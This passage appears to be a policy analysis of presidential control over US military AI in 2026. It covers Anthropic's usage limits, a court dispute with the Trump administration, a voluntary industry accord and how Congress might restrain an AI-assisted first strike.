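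Even Anthropic's limits would have given foreigners little protection. One applied only to surveillance of Americans, and the other to weapons that kill without human supervision. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. A president could have used Claude to help plan a strike on another country without breaking either limit, as long as an officer approved each target.

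*Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, published by Axios in September 2026, reports Trump's response to calls for rules on AI. A leader's claim about his own power is weak evidence, though a foreign analyst might conclude from it that the United States had become a personalist regime, at least on AI. The events of 2026 also partly contradict the claim. A federal judge suspended Trump's order against Anthropic within a month and later blocked it permanently. The company, which he had denounced, kept its limits, and investors valued it at almost $2 trillion in November. These outcomes would be unlikely in a state where nobody could restrain the leader.

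On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, by the Associated Press (2026), describes a voluntary agreement under which the companies would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump said he would choose someone to oversee it. Since nobody can enforce the accord in court, it is weak evidence that the president controls how the companies train their models. The evidence would be stronger if his overseer began choosing the auditors or deciding which behaviour they look for.

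So the best answer depends on what the AI is ordered to do. If a president told a military AI to spy on Americans, the courts, Congress and the supplier might all resist, and an outsider couldn't be sure who would win. If he told it to attack another country, it would probably obey him, and Congress would have to act quickly to stop the attack. An analyst can be more confident of this assessment than of one about Xi's control over China's military AI, because some of the American evidence is sworn testimony about the AI itself.

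A victory for Anthropic in the full appeals court would hardly change this conclusion. The company could refuse the Pentagon's terms without being shut out of the Pentagon's supply chain, but the Pentagon could still buy a model from another company that accepted them. A law requiring the military's AI to wait for a vote in Congress before a first strike would change the conclusion much more, unless the president also decided what counted as an emergency.
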